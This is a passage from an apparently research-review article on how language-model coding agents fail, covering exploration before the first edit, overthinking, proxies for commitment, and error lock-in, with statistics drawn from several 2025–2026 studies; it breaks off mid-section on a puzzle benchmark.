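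Ma and colleagues describe each step by its type of action, whether the step before it produced an error, and whether it falls in the first, middle or last third of the run. The revisit rate is the share of pairs of consecutive steps whose descriptions had already occurred in the run. The backtrack rate is the share that match the pair two places earlier. Neither rate uses file names or the content of edits, so an agent that alternates between editing and testing gets a high backtrack rate even if every edit improves the code. An agent that reads ten different files in a row also gets a high backtrack rate.

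A long run is also bound to repeat many of its pairs, because there are only 36 possible descriptions of a step. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their consistent measures are closely related and all effectively measure the complexity of the trajectory. The finding about revisits may therefore largely repeat the finding that failed runs are longer.

It also has the same weakness. Ma and colleagues compared each configuration's failures with its successes across different tasks, and they say their results mix the effects of behaviour and task difficulty. Their same-task comparisons cover only how scaffolds change behaviour, not how behaviour relates to success. Fewer revisits go with success in nearly every configuration, but this association could reverse on contested tasks, as the one between length and success did.

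### Whether the model or the scaffold drives behaviour

If a pattern comes from the scaffold, a study of one scaffold can't show how agents in general fail. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model is the main influence on both outcomes and behaviour, but Ma and colleagues conclude that the scaffold usually matters more for behaviour. These two studies and the experiments by Fan and colleagues all measured different things.

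| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mehtiyev and Assunção | How often two agents both solve or both fail a task | 71–93% with the same model, 47–88% with the same scaffold |
| Ma and colleagues | How much of the variation in an agent's mix of actions the scaffold explains when the model is the same | 33–78%, depending on the model |
| Ma and colleagues | How much of the variation in the link between run length and success each factor explains | Scaffold 64%, model family 10% |
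| Fan and colleagues | Change in solve rate when a command line replaces the scaffold's specialised tools | From −23.2 to +3.6 percentage points, depending on the model |

Mehtiyev and Assunção's agreement figures partly reflect differences in ability. SWE-agent solved 66.6% of the tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet and 15.1% with Claude 3 Opus. Because of that gap, those two agents can agree on at most 48.5% of the tasks, however similarly they work. That maximum is close to the lowest agreement in the study.

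Agreement between agents with the same model is more informative. Two agents with Claude Opus 4.5 each solved just under 80% of the tasks and had the same outcome on 93% of them. Chance alone would produce about 67% agreement at those solve rates, so the kappa is about 0.79. The scaffold also made less difference to the solve rate as models improved, with the gap between scaffolds falling from 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5. This is strong evidence that the model largely determines which tasks an agent solves, but two agents can solve the same tasks in different ways.

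Ma and colleagues' best evidence on behaviour comes from three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, each run in six to eight scaffolds. Each model's mix of actions differed widely between scaffolds, and most of the differences remained when the tasks were the same. Claude 4 Sonnet, the newest of the three, varied the most, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily behave the same way in every scaffold.

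The comparison of 64% with 10% is weaker. It concerns how closely run length is linked to success, not how long the runs are. The analysis also gave the scaffold an advantage, because it sorted the configurations into 43 scaffolds but only six model families. With so many categories, even randomly shuffled scaffold labels explained 33% of the variation on average. The 64% is well above that, but most scaffolds appeared with only one model family, so the two influences are hard to separate. Grouping models by family also combines weak and strong models from the same company, which probably makes the model look less important.

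Experiments avoid these problems because the researchers decide what changes. Fan and colleagues changed one component of their scaffold at a time. When they replaced the tools for reading, searching and editing files with a plain command line, the largest Nemotron-3 model solved slightly more of SWE-bench Verified, while the smallest fell from 25.2% to 10.2%. Mistral Medium 3.5 fell from 68.6% to 45.4%, but it did better with the plain command line on their benchmark of command-line tasks. The effect of the scaffold therefore depends on both the model and the task.

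The same experiment shows how a scaffold can produce what looks like a failure to commit. Mistral ended 1.2% of its SWE-bench runs without editing a file when it had the full set of tools, and 32.8% when it had only the command line. Fan and colleagues also limited how much text the model could take in at once. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and no removal or summarising of old output, 79% of SWE-bench runs ran out of room, and most runs ended while the agent was still looking for the bug. Someone who saw only those trajectories might think the agent explores endlessly and never decides, when the scaffold had actually cut it off.

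The conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The model affects whether an agent succeeds more than the scaffold does, especially among strong models, but the scaffold strongly affects how the agent behaves. A pattern of behaviour is therefore easiest to interpret across runs that use the same model and scaffold.

### Repeated runs at one task

The cleanest comparison is between an agent's successful and failed runs at the same task, which keeps the model, scaffold and difficulty the same. The runs still differ because a language model chooses each token partly at random, so it may open a different file or try a different repair in each run.

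*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the alternative can be, using an example in which an agent attempts two Django bugs ten times each. The agent solves one bug nine times and the other once. A predictor that does not use the content of the runs gives every attempt at the easier bug a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the harder one a 90% risk.

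There are ten failed and ten successful runs, which make 100 pairs of a failure and a success. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the harder bug and the success on the easier one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs are on the same bug and have the same score, which counts as half right. The predictor gets the last pair wrong. Its AUROC is

$$\frac{81 + \frac{1}{2} \times 18}{100} = 0.90$$

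Within each task, the predictor's AUROC is exactly 0.5, so it is no better than chance at separating good attempts at either bug from bad ones, despite seeming excellent overall.

The same thing happens with real data. In one collection of 80,036 SWE-agent runs by three Llama 3 models, a predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of 0.945. Predictors that used features of the run itself, such as error messages, repetition and the variety of tools, did much worse when comparing attempts by the same model at the same task.

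| Steps observed | AUROC across all runs | AUROC within the same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The signs of failure became clearer as the runs went on, which fits the idea that some runs gradually go wrong. But they were clear only for weaker models. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for the first 20 steps. In a third collection, with 17 models, the AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Patterns that look characteristic of failure in older or smaller models may therefore be much harder to find in newer ones.

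Repeated runs also better show how length relates to success. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, four times on each SWE-bench Verified task with OpenHands. They ranked the four runs by the number of tokens used, which rises with the number of steps. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off.

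When the same agent attempts the same task, longer runs are not clearly better or worse. The large differences along the rows of Mehtiyev and Assunção's grid probably reflect task difficulty more than how the agents worked.

Bai and colleagues also found that agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more in expensive runs than in cheap ones, which they describe as a sign of inefficient search. However, they did not compare failures with successes. The expensive runs were about as accurate as the moderately priced ones, so the extra repetition may have wasted money without causing many failures.

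*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) directly compared failures and successes in about 7,000 runs on Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use ordinary software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Each of 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 cases, a model both succeeded and failed at the same task.

For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other companies' models. If $T$ is the set of tools in a run and $C$ is this usual set, the overlap between them is

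$$\frac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|}$$

A run that used three of four usual tools and one unusual tool would score 3/5, or 0.6. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task, a small but statistically clear difference. Lee found no reliable difference in the first half of the runs, and the gap appeared only towards the end. After an agent used an unusual tool, the chance that its next tool was also unusual rose by 22.7 percentage points.

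Lee interprets this as gradual drift that causes failure. The comparison rules out differences in ability and difficulty as explanations, but it doesn't show that the unusual tools caused the failures. Suppose an agent misreads a spreadsheet early on, notices that something is wrong and tries other tools to recover. The misreading would then cause both the failure and the unusual tools. Although chance decided which runs contained the misreading, the tools were not assigned at random. The late appearance of the gap fits this explanation as well as it fits Lee's. Loops in failed runs raise the same problem, since an agent may loop because it is already lost.

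Repeated runs are also expensive, and many can't be used here because only tasks with both successful and failed runs allow a comparison. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It solved 77 every time and 28 never, and the researchers considered only 21 tasks balanced enough for a failed run to be informative. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, 28% of model-task pairs had both outcomes within three attempts.

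More attempts help. If an agent solves a task with probability $q$, the probability that $r$ attempts include both a success and a failure is

$$1 - q^r - (1-q)^r$$

If attempts are independent, an agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 27% chance of failing at least once in three attempts and a 65% chance in ten. But on SWE-bench Verified, the strongest models would produce few failures even with ten attempts at each task.

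If an agent can't solve a task at all, even unlimited attempts would yield no successes to compare with its failures. In Lee's data, the model failed all three attempts in 65% of model-task pairs. More attempts might produce successes in some of those pairs, but the comparison leaves out most of the failures, and agents may fail for different reasons on tasks they can't solve than on tasks they sometimes solve.

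## Exploration before the first change

The opening steps of a run are easier to interpret than late patterns, such as the unusual tool choices Lee found, because little can have gone wrong yet. The main question about these early steps is how much an agent should explore before it changes the code.

### What exploration does

Exploration reduces the agent's uncertainty about the problem. Information theory offers a way to measure this. If an agent gives explanation *i* of a bug the probability $p_i$, its uncertainty in bits is

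$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and an action explores if the agent can expect the result to lower $H$.

Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in any of four functions, so the entropy $H$ is 2 bits. A script that shows whether the data is already wrong after the second function rules out two of them and reduces $H$ by 1 bit. Reading a file that would look the same whichever function is at fault doesn't reduce $H$. Such reading is aimless, but a rule that labels every read as exploration would still count it.

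The agent could also change one of the four functions and see whether the bug goes away. Even if repairing the faulty function always fixes the bug, this removes only about 0.8 bits of uncertainty on average, because three times out of four it rules out just one function. If repairs can be wrong, a failed attempt is harder to interpret, since the agent may have repaired the right function badly. The agent also has to undo the failed change. Trying a change yields information, but often less than a well-chosen test would.

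Nobody can observe an agent's probabilities, so researchers usually treat the steps before the first edit as exploration. Writing a script that reproduces the bug creates a file, but it is still exploration because it leaves the program under repair unchanged and the result helps the agent choose between explanations. Mehtiyev and Assunção recognise such scripts by names like `reproduce_*.py`, so writing one should not register as the first edit. An edit to the source code can also be exploratory, as when an agent adds a temporary print statement to find something out.

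### When agents make their first edit

Mehtiyev and Assunção looked at how their 19 agents used the first ten steps of each run. Agents that made their first edit later solved more tasks (rank correlation +0.68), while those that spent more of the ten steps editing solved fewer (correlation −0.78). At one extreme, an agent with Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at step 9.4 on average and solved nearly 80% of the tasks. At the other, SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus made its first edit at step 0 and solved 15%.

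The two correlations are nearly the same finding, because an agent that first edits at the ninth step can spend at most two of its first ten steps editing. Both also compare agents whose models differ greatly in strength. Stronger models may read more at the start and write better repairs, in which case making Claude 3 Opus edit later would not help it much.

Task complexity, which Mehtiyev and Assunção measured by the number of lines in the reference patch, hardly affected when the same agents made their first edit. Among the six agents they plotted, Claude 3 Opus first edited at step 0 and Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands at about step 9.5, whether the patch was small or large. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that agents follow a fixed strategy. The developers in Alaboudi and LaToza's recordings, by contrast, made their first edit much later in long debugging episodes than in short ones.

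Part of this uniformity may come from the measurements. An agent that waits until step 9.5 has little room to wait longer within a ten-step window. An agent also can't know in advance how many lines the repair will need, and a one-line repair can be harder to find than a long one. Editing at step 0 on every task, before opening any file, is also odd. Some of those edits may be to new files, such as test scripts that the rules failed to recognise.

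If openings really are fixed, they are of little use for spotting a run that is going wrong. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest a monitor that flags early edits in the first ten steps. It would flag nearly every run by Claude 3 Opus and hardly any by Claude Opus 4.5, so it would mostly identify weak agents. After ten steps, the predictors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used were also of little use for assessing repeated attempts at the same task, though they did not include the timing of the first edit.

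Whether an agent explores at all before editing is even less informative. Ma and colleagues could test exploring first as a rule for success in only 40 of their 126 configurations, apparently because in most of the others the agent explored first in nearly every run. They also found that much exploration happens later. In one group of 25 configurations, with runs of about 14 steps, 96% of exploration fell in the first quarter of the run. In another group of 24, with runs of about 44 steps, only 18% did, less than the 25% that an even spread would give.

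### How much reading is too much

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, measured the cost of exploring in 16,758 runs by GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models. Their method, TrajEval, compares the files an agent viewed, $F_T$, with the files that the reference patch changes, $F^*$. The precision of the search is

$$\frac{|F^* \cap F_T|}{|F_T|}$$

or the share of viewed files that the patch changes. It averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 in the three scaffolds they tested. From this, Kim and colleagues conclude that agents inspect 8 to 12 times more files than necessary, and 17 to 25 times more functions. The raw counts give a smaller ratio. Agents viewed 7.8 to 9.5 files per task and the average patch changes 1.4, so they viewed about six or seven times as many files as the patch changes.

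One objection to counting only the files a patch changes as relevant is that a programmer has to read more code than they change. To repair a function safely, an agent may need to know which other functions call it and what they expect. Kim and colleagues tested a wider standard that adds the direct callers and callees of each patched function, along with the files that contain them. This makes the set of relevant files 11.7 times larger, or about 12 files for a patch that changes one. By that standard agents read too little, because they viewed 29% of the relevant files on average, compared with 76% under the narrow standard. Kim and colleagues describe the wide set as an upper limit on what an agent could reasonably need and the narrow one as a lower limit.

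*ContextBench* (2026) falls between these limits. Experienced developers worked outward from the reference patches of 1,136 tasks and marked the code that someone would need to read, which came to about four files per task. To check that they had marked enough, they gave GPT-5 only this code and saw whether one of several attempts passed the tests. The two studies share two scaffolds:

| Standard | Files per task | Precision, SWE-agent | Precision, OpenHands |
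|---|---|---|---|
| Files the patch changes (Kim and colleagues) | 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Files developers marked as needed (*ContextBench*) | 4.0 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

By the developers' standard, agents open about two files for every one they need. The comparison is inexact because the *ContextBench* figures cover only GPT-5 on harder tasks, while Kim and colleagues' figures combine strong and weak models. Still, most of the apparent waste seems to result from the narrow standard.

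Even the developers' standard relies on hindsight, because they knew where the bug was, whereas an agent has to read some files just to rule them out. Similarly, some files not marked as relevant may still be useful, so *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), which tests how well search tools find relevant files, does not use the share of unmarked files as a main score.

Reading more than necessary also didn't clearly reduce success. Of the five scaffolds in *ContextBench*, Prometheus had the lowest precision (0.34) and solved the most tasks (51.2%). The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, had the highest precision (0.71) and solved 47.2%. All five missed more than a quarter of the files the developers had marked, so agents that read too much can still miss what they need. *ContextBench* also reports that agents often look at relevant code and then fail to use it in the final repair, which more exploration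 wouldn't fix.

### Exploring too little

In other settings, researchers have found language models exploring too little. The simplest is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown average rewards. Trying an unfamiliar option gives information but may bring a lower reward, so a good strategy is to try everything for a while and then mostly stick with the best. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes language models as often greedy in these games, choosing whichever option has given the best rewards so far. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), which tested GPT-4, models often settled early on a worse option unless the prompt explicitly told them to explore.

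*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) used a similar game in which a model delegates work in each of 50 rounds to one of two other agents, one better than the other. Over 30 runs, the models tended to settle on one agent within the first few rounds and choose it almost every time from then on. In many runs, it was the worse agent. A standard algorithm, which gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried, mostly chose the better agent.

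*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in more capable models playing search games. In one game, the model searches a hidden curve that has many moderate peaks and one much higher, narrow peak. It picks points one at a time, and its score is the highest value it finds as a share of the maximum. A simple program that spreads 80% of its picks over the whole range, then places the rest near the best point found, scored 94% with 36 picks and 97% with 48. GPT-5 without extended reasoning scored 85% and 72% respectively. With 36 picks, GPT-5-mini scored lower with reasoning (61%) than without it (85%).

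These games exaggerate the problem, because the researchers deliberately included attractive but inferior solutions. Scores on them also don't track general ability. In a game about exploring the branches of a tree, the small model Qwen3-4B reached 95% of the maximum with 60 queries, while GPT-5 reached only 77%. Bandits also differ from coding, where an agent loses only time and tokens when it reads another file.

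Models have improved more between generations on open-ended tasks. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used the video game Little Alchemy 2, in which a player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements to make new ones. Only about 1.3% of possible combinations work. In 500 attempts, GPT-4o found 35 elements, people found 42 on average, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 177.

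Most of the models preferred elements they had rarely used. People also favoured elements likely to open up many further combinations, and o1 did so even more strongly. For example, they favoured "human", which leads to 83 new elements, over "alien", which leads to one. However, o1 may also have known more of the game's recipes from its training data. Similarly, for a coding agent, opening a file that leads to the rest of the relevant code is more useful than opening just any unread file.

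In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in three text-based worlds that simulate a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. They use the term "premature exploitation" for acting on prior knowledge before learning enough about the environment. Each model had up to 100 steps to explore without a task. The researchers listed in advance the places, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer should discover, and measured the share each model found. They then gave each model's notes to Qwen3-4B and measured how its success rate on tasks changed.

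| Model that explored | Share discovered | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to complete tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |

Poor exploration was worse than none, perhaps because the notes were incomplete or misleading. Claude Opus 4.5 explored well when asked to, but this doesn't show how much it explores when it has a task to finish. Training Qwen3-4B solely to complete tasks made it explore less. When Ye and colleagues also rewarded it for discovering things, its success rate was 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after task training alone, even without a separate exploration stage. This is causal evidence that too little exploration was reducing the success rate of at least this small model, though the gain is modest.

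Exploration may matter more on harder tasks. *Clearing the Fog* (2026), which also trained agents to explore, found that they explored more in harder environments and gained most on tasks that required gathering a lot of information before deciding. Unlike the coding agents above, these agents evidently adapted their early steps to the task.

Newer models still miss items when they stop searching early. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests whether agents can find the item that someone refers to in conversation. Among the stronger models, 70–92% of failures happened before the right item had appeared in the search results. Once it had appeared, they chose it 87–91% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash searched more widely than Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and had found the right item in 75% of cases by its tenth step. Claude Code made very few unnecessary searches and still found it in 72%.

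### Reasoning instead of acting

An agent can also spend too long thinking without gathering any information. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, define overthinking as excessive reliance on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They ran 19 models from 2024 and early 2025 on SWE-bench Verified with OpenHands. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then gave each of 3,908 runs an overthinking score from 0 to 10, without knowing whether the run had succeeded. It looked for three patterns:

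- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent keeps planning and makes little progress.
- **Rogue actions:** after an error, the agent issues several dependent actions at once without waiting for the results.
- **Premature disengagement:** the agent stops because it has predicted the outcome, without checking it.

Only analysis paralysis resembles a failure to commit. In the other two patterns, the agent acts or stops too soon. A high score can therefore result from opposite mistakes, so it can't be used to count the runs that failed through endless planning.

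Models with higher average overthinking scores solved fewer tasks, but smaller models also tended to score higher, so this may again reflect differences in ability. A comparison within one model is more convincing. With low reasoning effort, o1 solved 21.0% of the tasks. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each task and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3%. Lower scores therefore tended to go with better runs on the same task, though Claude may also have been reacting to other signs of a poor run when it assigned the scores.

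Reasoning for longer was not itself the problem. With high reasoning effort, o1 solved more tasks (29.1%) than with low effort and had a slightly lower overthinking score (2.4 against 2.8). Reasoning models had a higher average score than other models, 3.5 against 2.2, but the difference is far short of the "nearly three times" that Cuadron and colleagues mention in their text.

The way the model called its tools made a larger difference. With function calling, in which a model requests tools in a fixed format that its developer supports, o1's score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and it solved 47.7% of the tasks. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that function calling explains the whole improvement, because it helped o1 much less on another benchmark. Still, much of the apparent preference for thinking over acting may have come from an awkward connection between the model and its tools. Function calling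 is now common, so these scores probably exaggerate the problem in current agents.

In Kim and colleagues' data, which come from somewhat newer models, agents rarely found the right code without trying to change it. Among 914 failed SWE-agent runs that had reached the right code on SWE-bench Verified, only 16 (1.8%) never tried to edit the right file. The share was higher, at 8.6% of 455 runs, on PolyBench Verified, a benchmark in four programming languages. Both figures may be too low because the analysis left out runs that ended before making a readable edit.

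Kim and colleagues read ten of the PolyBench runs. In four, the agent viewed the right file three to five times, wrote only reproduction scripts and submitted an empty or unrelated patch. In the other six, it read the right file thoroughly, decided the fix belonged in a neighbouring module and edited that module instead.

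## Commitment and settling too early

In the six PolyBench runs where the agent read the right file and then edited a neighbouring module, the agent had committed to a location for the repair, but it was the wrong one. To count such failures, researchers have to know when an agent commits, and commitment is the hardest phase to observe. Exploration shows up in the trajectory as searches and file reads, and verification as test runs, but no tool call marks when an agent settles on an explanation.

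### Four stand-ins for commitment

Researchers therefore need an observable proxy for commitment. A good test case is GPT-4's run on the bug astropy-13579, which Mehtiyev and Assunção contrasted with Kimi K2's. GPT-4 began with an edit at step 1. If it was guessing and had no theory of the bug, a good proxy should not count that edit as a commitment.

The first edit is the simplest stand-in for commitment, but it fails this test because it counts a guess as a decision. It can also come after the decision, as in the invented run with the export function, where the agent names the cause two steps before it edits. The finding that agents with later first edits solve more tasks is therefore about when agents edit, which may not be when they decide.

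A stricter stand-in for commitment is the first surviving edit, the earliest change still in the code when the agent submits it. If GPT-4 kept overwriting its own work, its first surviving edit would come near the end of the run, which seems fairer. This measure also excludes temporary print statements. But nobody can tell during a run whether an edit will survive, and some edits survive only because the agent forgot about them or ran out of steps. The measure also misses any commitment that the agent later gives up.

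Another approach is to follow the explanations that the agent states and look for the point where one of them comes to dominate. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRewind*, do this for agents that research a question on the web. They give each of *K* competing hypotheses a probability and measure how far a commitment reduces the entropy *H*, the measure of uncertainty from the previous section:

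$$\kappa = \frac{H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}}{\log K}$$

If four explanations start out equally likely, and the agent then gives one a probability of 85% and the others 5% each, κ is about 0.58. A value of 1 would mean the agent went from complete uncertainty to certainty.

The formula has no defined value for GPT-4's run. If the agent wrote down no explanation, there is nothing to measure. If it named just one, *K* is 1, the entropy is zero before and after, and the formula becomes 0/0. The measure requires rival hypotheses, which an agent that jumps to a conclusion is least likely to state. Abaskohi and colleagues address this by prompting a language model for alternatives, but the probabilities may then reflect that model's assessment of the evidence more than the agent's. An agent may also settle on a conclusion well before writing it down, as the studies of written reasoning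 showed.

The fourth stand-in uses the model's internal activity instead of its text. Researchers run the agent several times on the same task and compare the activity at the same step of each run. If the activity has converged, the agent may have settled. This measure would probably be misleading for GPT-4's run too. At step 1, the model has seen only its instructions and the bug report, which are the same in every run, so its activity would be similar whether or not it had a theory. Outside researchers also can't read GPT-4's internal activity, so in practice the method requires a model with public weights.

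None of the four identifies the guess reliably. The surviving edit comes closest, but only after the run is over.

### Convergence across repeated runs

Mehta and Datta developed the internal measure in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, whose monitor of partial runs was discussed earlier. Their agent used Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, to answer questions from HotpotQA, many of which require combining facts from several documents. The agent could search, retrieve a document or give its final answer. It attempted 50 easy and 50 hard questions, ten times each.

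At the end of each step, Mehta and Datta recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that one layer of the model computes from the text so far. They compared hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state of run *i* at a given step, the measure for a question with *n* runs is the average over all pairs:

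$$\text{Sim} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{\mathbf{h}_i \cdot \mathbf{h}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{h}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{h}_j \rVert}$$

Ten runs give 45 pairs. Mehta and Datta then checked whether questions whose runs had similar hidden states also varied less in the number of steps per run. They measured this variation as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean, so runs of 12 and 13 steps vary less than runs of 5 and 25.

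At step 4, they did, with a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and variability, which accounts for about 12% of the differences in variability between questions. The correlation was absent at steps 1 and 2 and weaker at step 5 than at step 4. The table shows the step-4 correlation when Mehta and Datta split the questions or controlled for other factors.

| Questions and controls | Correlation |
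|---|---|
| All 94 questions with enough data | −0.35 |
| Easy questions only | −0.57 |
| Hard questions only | −0.02 |
| All, controlling for accuracy and difficulty | −0.45 |
| All, controlling for which documents the runs retrieved | −0.31 |
| All, controlling for the full retrieved text | 0.09 |

The link disappears on hard questions, where settling early is probably most dangerous. The last row raises an even more serious problem. If all ten runs retrieve the same article, the model works from nearly the same text each time, so its hidden states and next steps will tend to be alike. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted steadiness better (−0.63) than the hidden states did, and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the remaining correlation was indistinguishable from zero. They found stronger correlations with Qwen-2.5-72B (−0.65) and on a second set of questions, StrategyQA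 (−0.83), but shared text may explain those as well.

The measure also doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.903 on the 62 questions the agent nearly always got right, and 0.932 on the 21 it nearly always got wrong while mostly giving the same answer. The difference was not reliable. Mehta and Datta conclude that they are measuring stability, not correctness. They add that they never observe an agent rejecting a correction in their experiments, which is the behavior that would make a commitment premature.

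A more basic problem with comparing runs is that the similarity of their hidden states doesn't measure commitment. Two runs that commit firmly to different suspects may have very different hidden states, while ten runs that are all undecided between the same two suspects may have nearly identical ones. Agreement between runs does show that the agent behaves predictably on a question, which is useful to know.

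### Twelve short repairs that no agent found

Reading what agents submitted gives better evidence about wrong commitments. Of the 55 SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of Mehtiyev and Assunção's 19 agents solved, twelve have a reference patch that changes two to eight lines in a single file. The benchmark's reviewers estimated that a developer would need less than 15 minutes for four of the twelve and less than an hour for the other eight. The patches were not significantly longer than those of 25 comparable tasks that every agent solved.

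Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best-performing agents' runs on the twelve tasks. In every run the agent found the right file, but the researchers conclude that in ten tasks it then worked at the wrong level of the system, usually by treating a symptom where the developers had removed the cause.

In matplotlib-23476, for example, the bug affects figures on high-resolution screens, such as those of newer Macs. The plotting library matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution for such a screen and keeps the original value in the variable `_original_dpi`. When a program saves the figure for later use, Python calls the method `__getstate__`, which wrongly saves the doubled value. Loading the figure doubles it again, so repeated saving and loading raises the resolution from 200 to 400 to 800.

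The developers fixed this with three lines in `figure.py` that restore the original resolution before saving. The best agent took 61 steps. It found `figure.py` and understood that the resolution was doubling, but it tried to fix the same symptom by editing four files that handle the display to prevent the doubling.

This agent committed to a partly correct explanation and carried out a plan based on it across four files. The same seems true of most of the twelve tasks, though "wrong level" is a loose description of some of them. In one, the agent apparently used the fix that the bug report suggested, while the developers redesigned the code. In another, it got the control flow wrong. The two tasks outside the group of ten failed for other reasons. In matplotlib-21568, the agent lacked knowledge of the typesetting language TeX. In django-15098, it wrote a correct repair and then abandoned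 it, and this is the only run that looks like a failure to stay committed.

These commitments were wrong, but it isn't clear that they were premature. A commitment is premature if it comes so early that later contrary evidence no longer changes the plan. Mehtiyev and Assunção report that the agents' repairs passed the agents' own tests, so the agents had seen no contrary evidence. They may have needed better tests more than a greater willingness to change their plans.

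The benchmark's tests may also be at fault. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests appear to demand more than the task description specifies. Among tasks rated at under 15 minutes, the top 30 submissions solved an average of 41% of the flagged tasks and 93% of the others. On some flagged tasks, all 30 submissions failed. The researchers regraded 745 patches for those tasks, and 73% changed from failing to passing. Tasks that look easy but that nobody solves may therefore well have faulty tests. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's comparison, the never-solved tasks also had about twice as many tests that a repair must change from failing to passing as the always-solved tasks (2.4 against 1.2), which creates more ways for a reasonable repair to be rejected.

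It's not known how many of the twelve tasks have this fault. If most do, the agents' choice of level was sometimes a defensible alternative rather than an error. Either way, the agents had committed to a plan.

### Errors that lock in

Twelve tasks are too few to show how common wrong commitments are. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. The runs come from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and two people checked them against the full trajectory. Their agreement on the main labels was high, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94.

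For each failed run, the annotators marked three points: the decisive error that led to the failure, the lock-in after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. At the median, these came at steps 7, 12 and 16 of a 27-step run. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project.

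Lock-in resembles premature commitment, but the annotators identified it in hindsight, when no recovery had followed. It does not mean that recovery was impossible or that the agent had stopped considering alternatives. An agent that lacks knowledge it needs also locks in.

The most common cause of the decisive errors, at 30.7%, was a false premise, where the agent acted on an assumption that it hadn't checked. In another 3.7% the agent acted before doing basic checks, and in 4.1% it carried on despite evidence against its assumption. If all three count as settling too early, they account for 38.5% of failures. By the strict definition, which requires the agent to disregard contrary evidence, only the 4.1% clearly qualify. Missing knowledge caused 24.0% of failures, and forgotten or ignored requirements caused 14.9%.

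One of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons suggests that disregarded evidence matters more than that. About three-quarters of both successful and failed runs contained a visible error signal. The agent responded to at least one such signal in 92% of successful runs, but did so before lock-in in only 37% of failed runs. Schoenfeld's mathematician differed from his students in the same way. But the comparison favours successful runs, because they never lock in and the agent has the whole run in which to respond. In failed runs, the first signal often came after lock-in. The difference is probably real but smaller than these percentages suggest.

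Wrong assumptions are less prominent in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), which tests agents in long coding sessions where a simulated user brings up requirements along the way. In an audit of 287 failed runs, GPT-5.5 could give each run several labels. Misinterpretations and bad assumptions made up about 14% of the labels. Programming errors made up about a third, as did forgotten requirements, which are neither a failure to commit nor a case of committing too early.

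### A test of cause in puzzles

All of this evidence is observational, so it can't show that committing too early causes failure. The best experiment so far uses puzzles rather than code. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) gave language models six kinds of grid puzzle to solve by reasoning alone. In Bridges, the player connects numbered islands so that each has as many bridges as its number and all are linked. In Undead, the player places monsters in a grid with mirrors so that the right number are visible from each edge.

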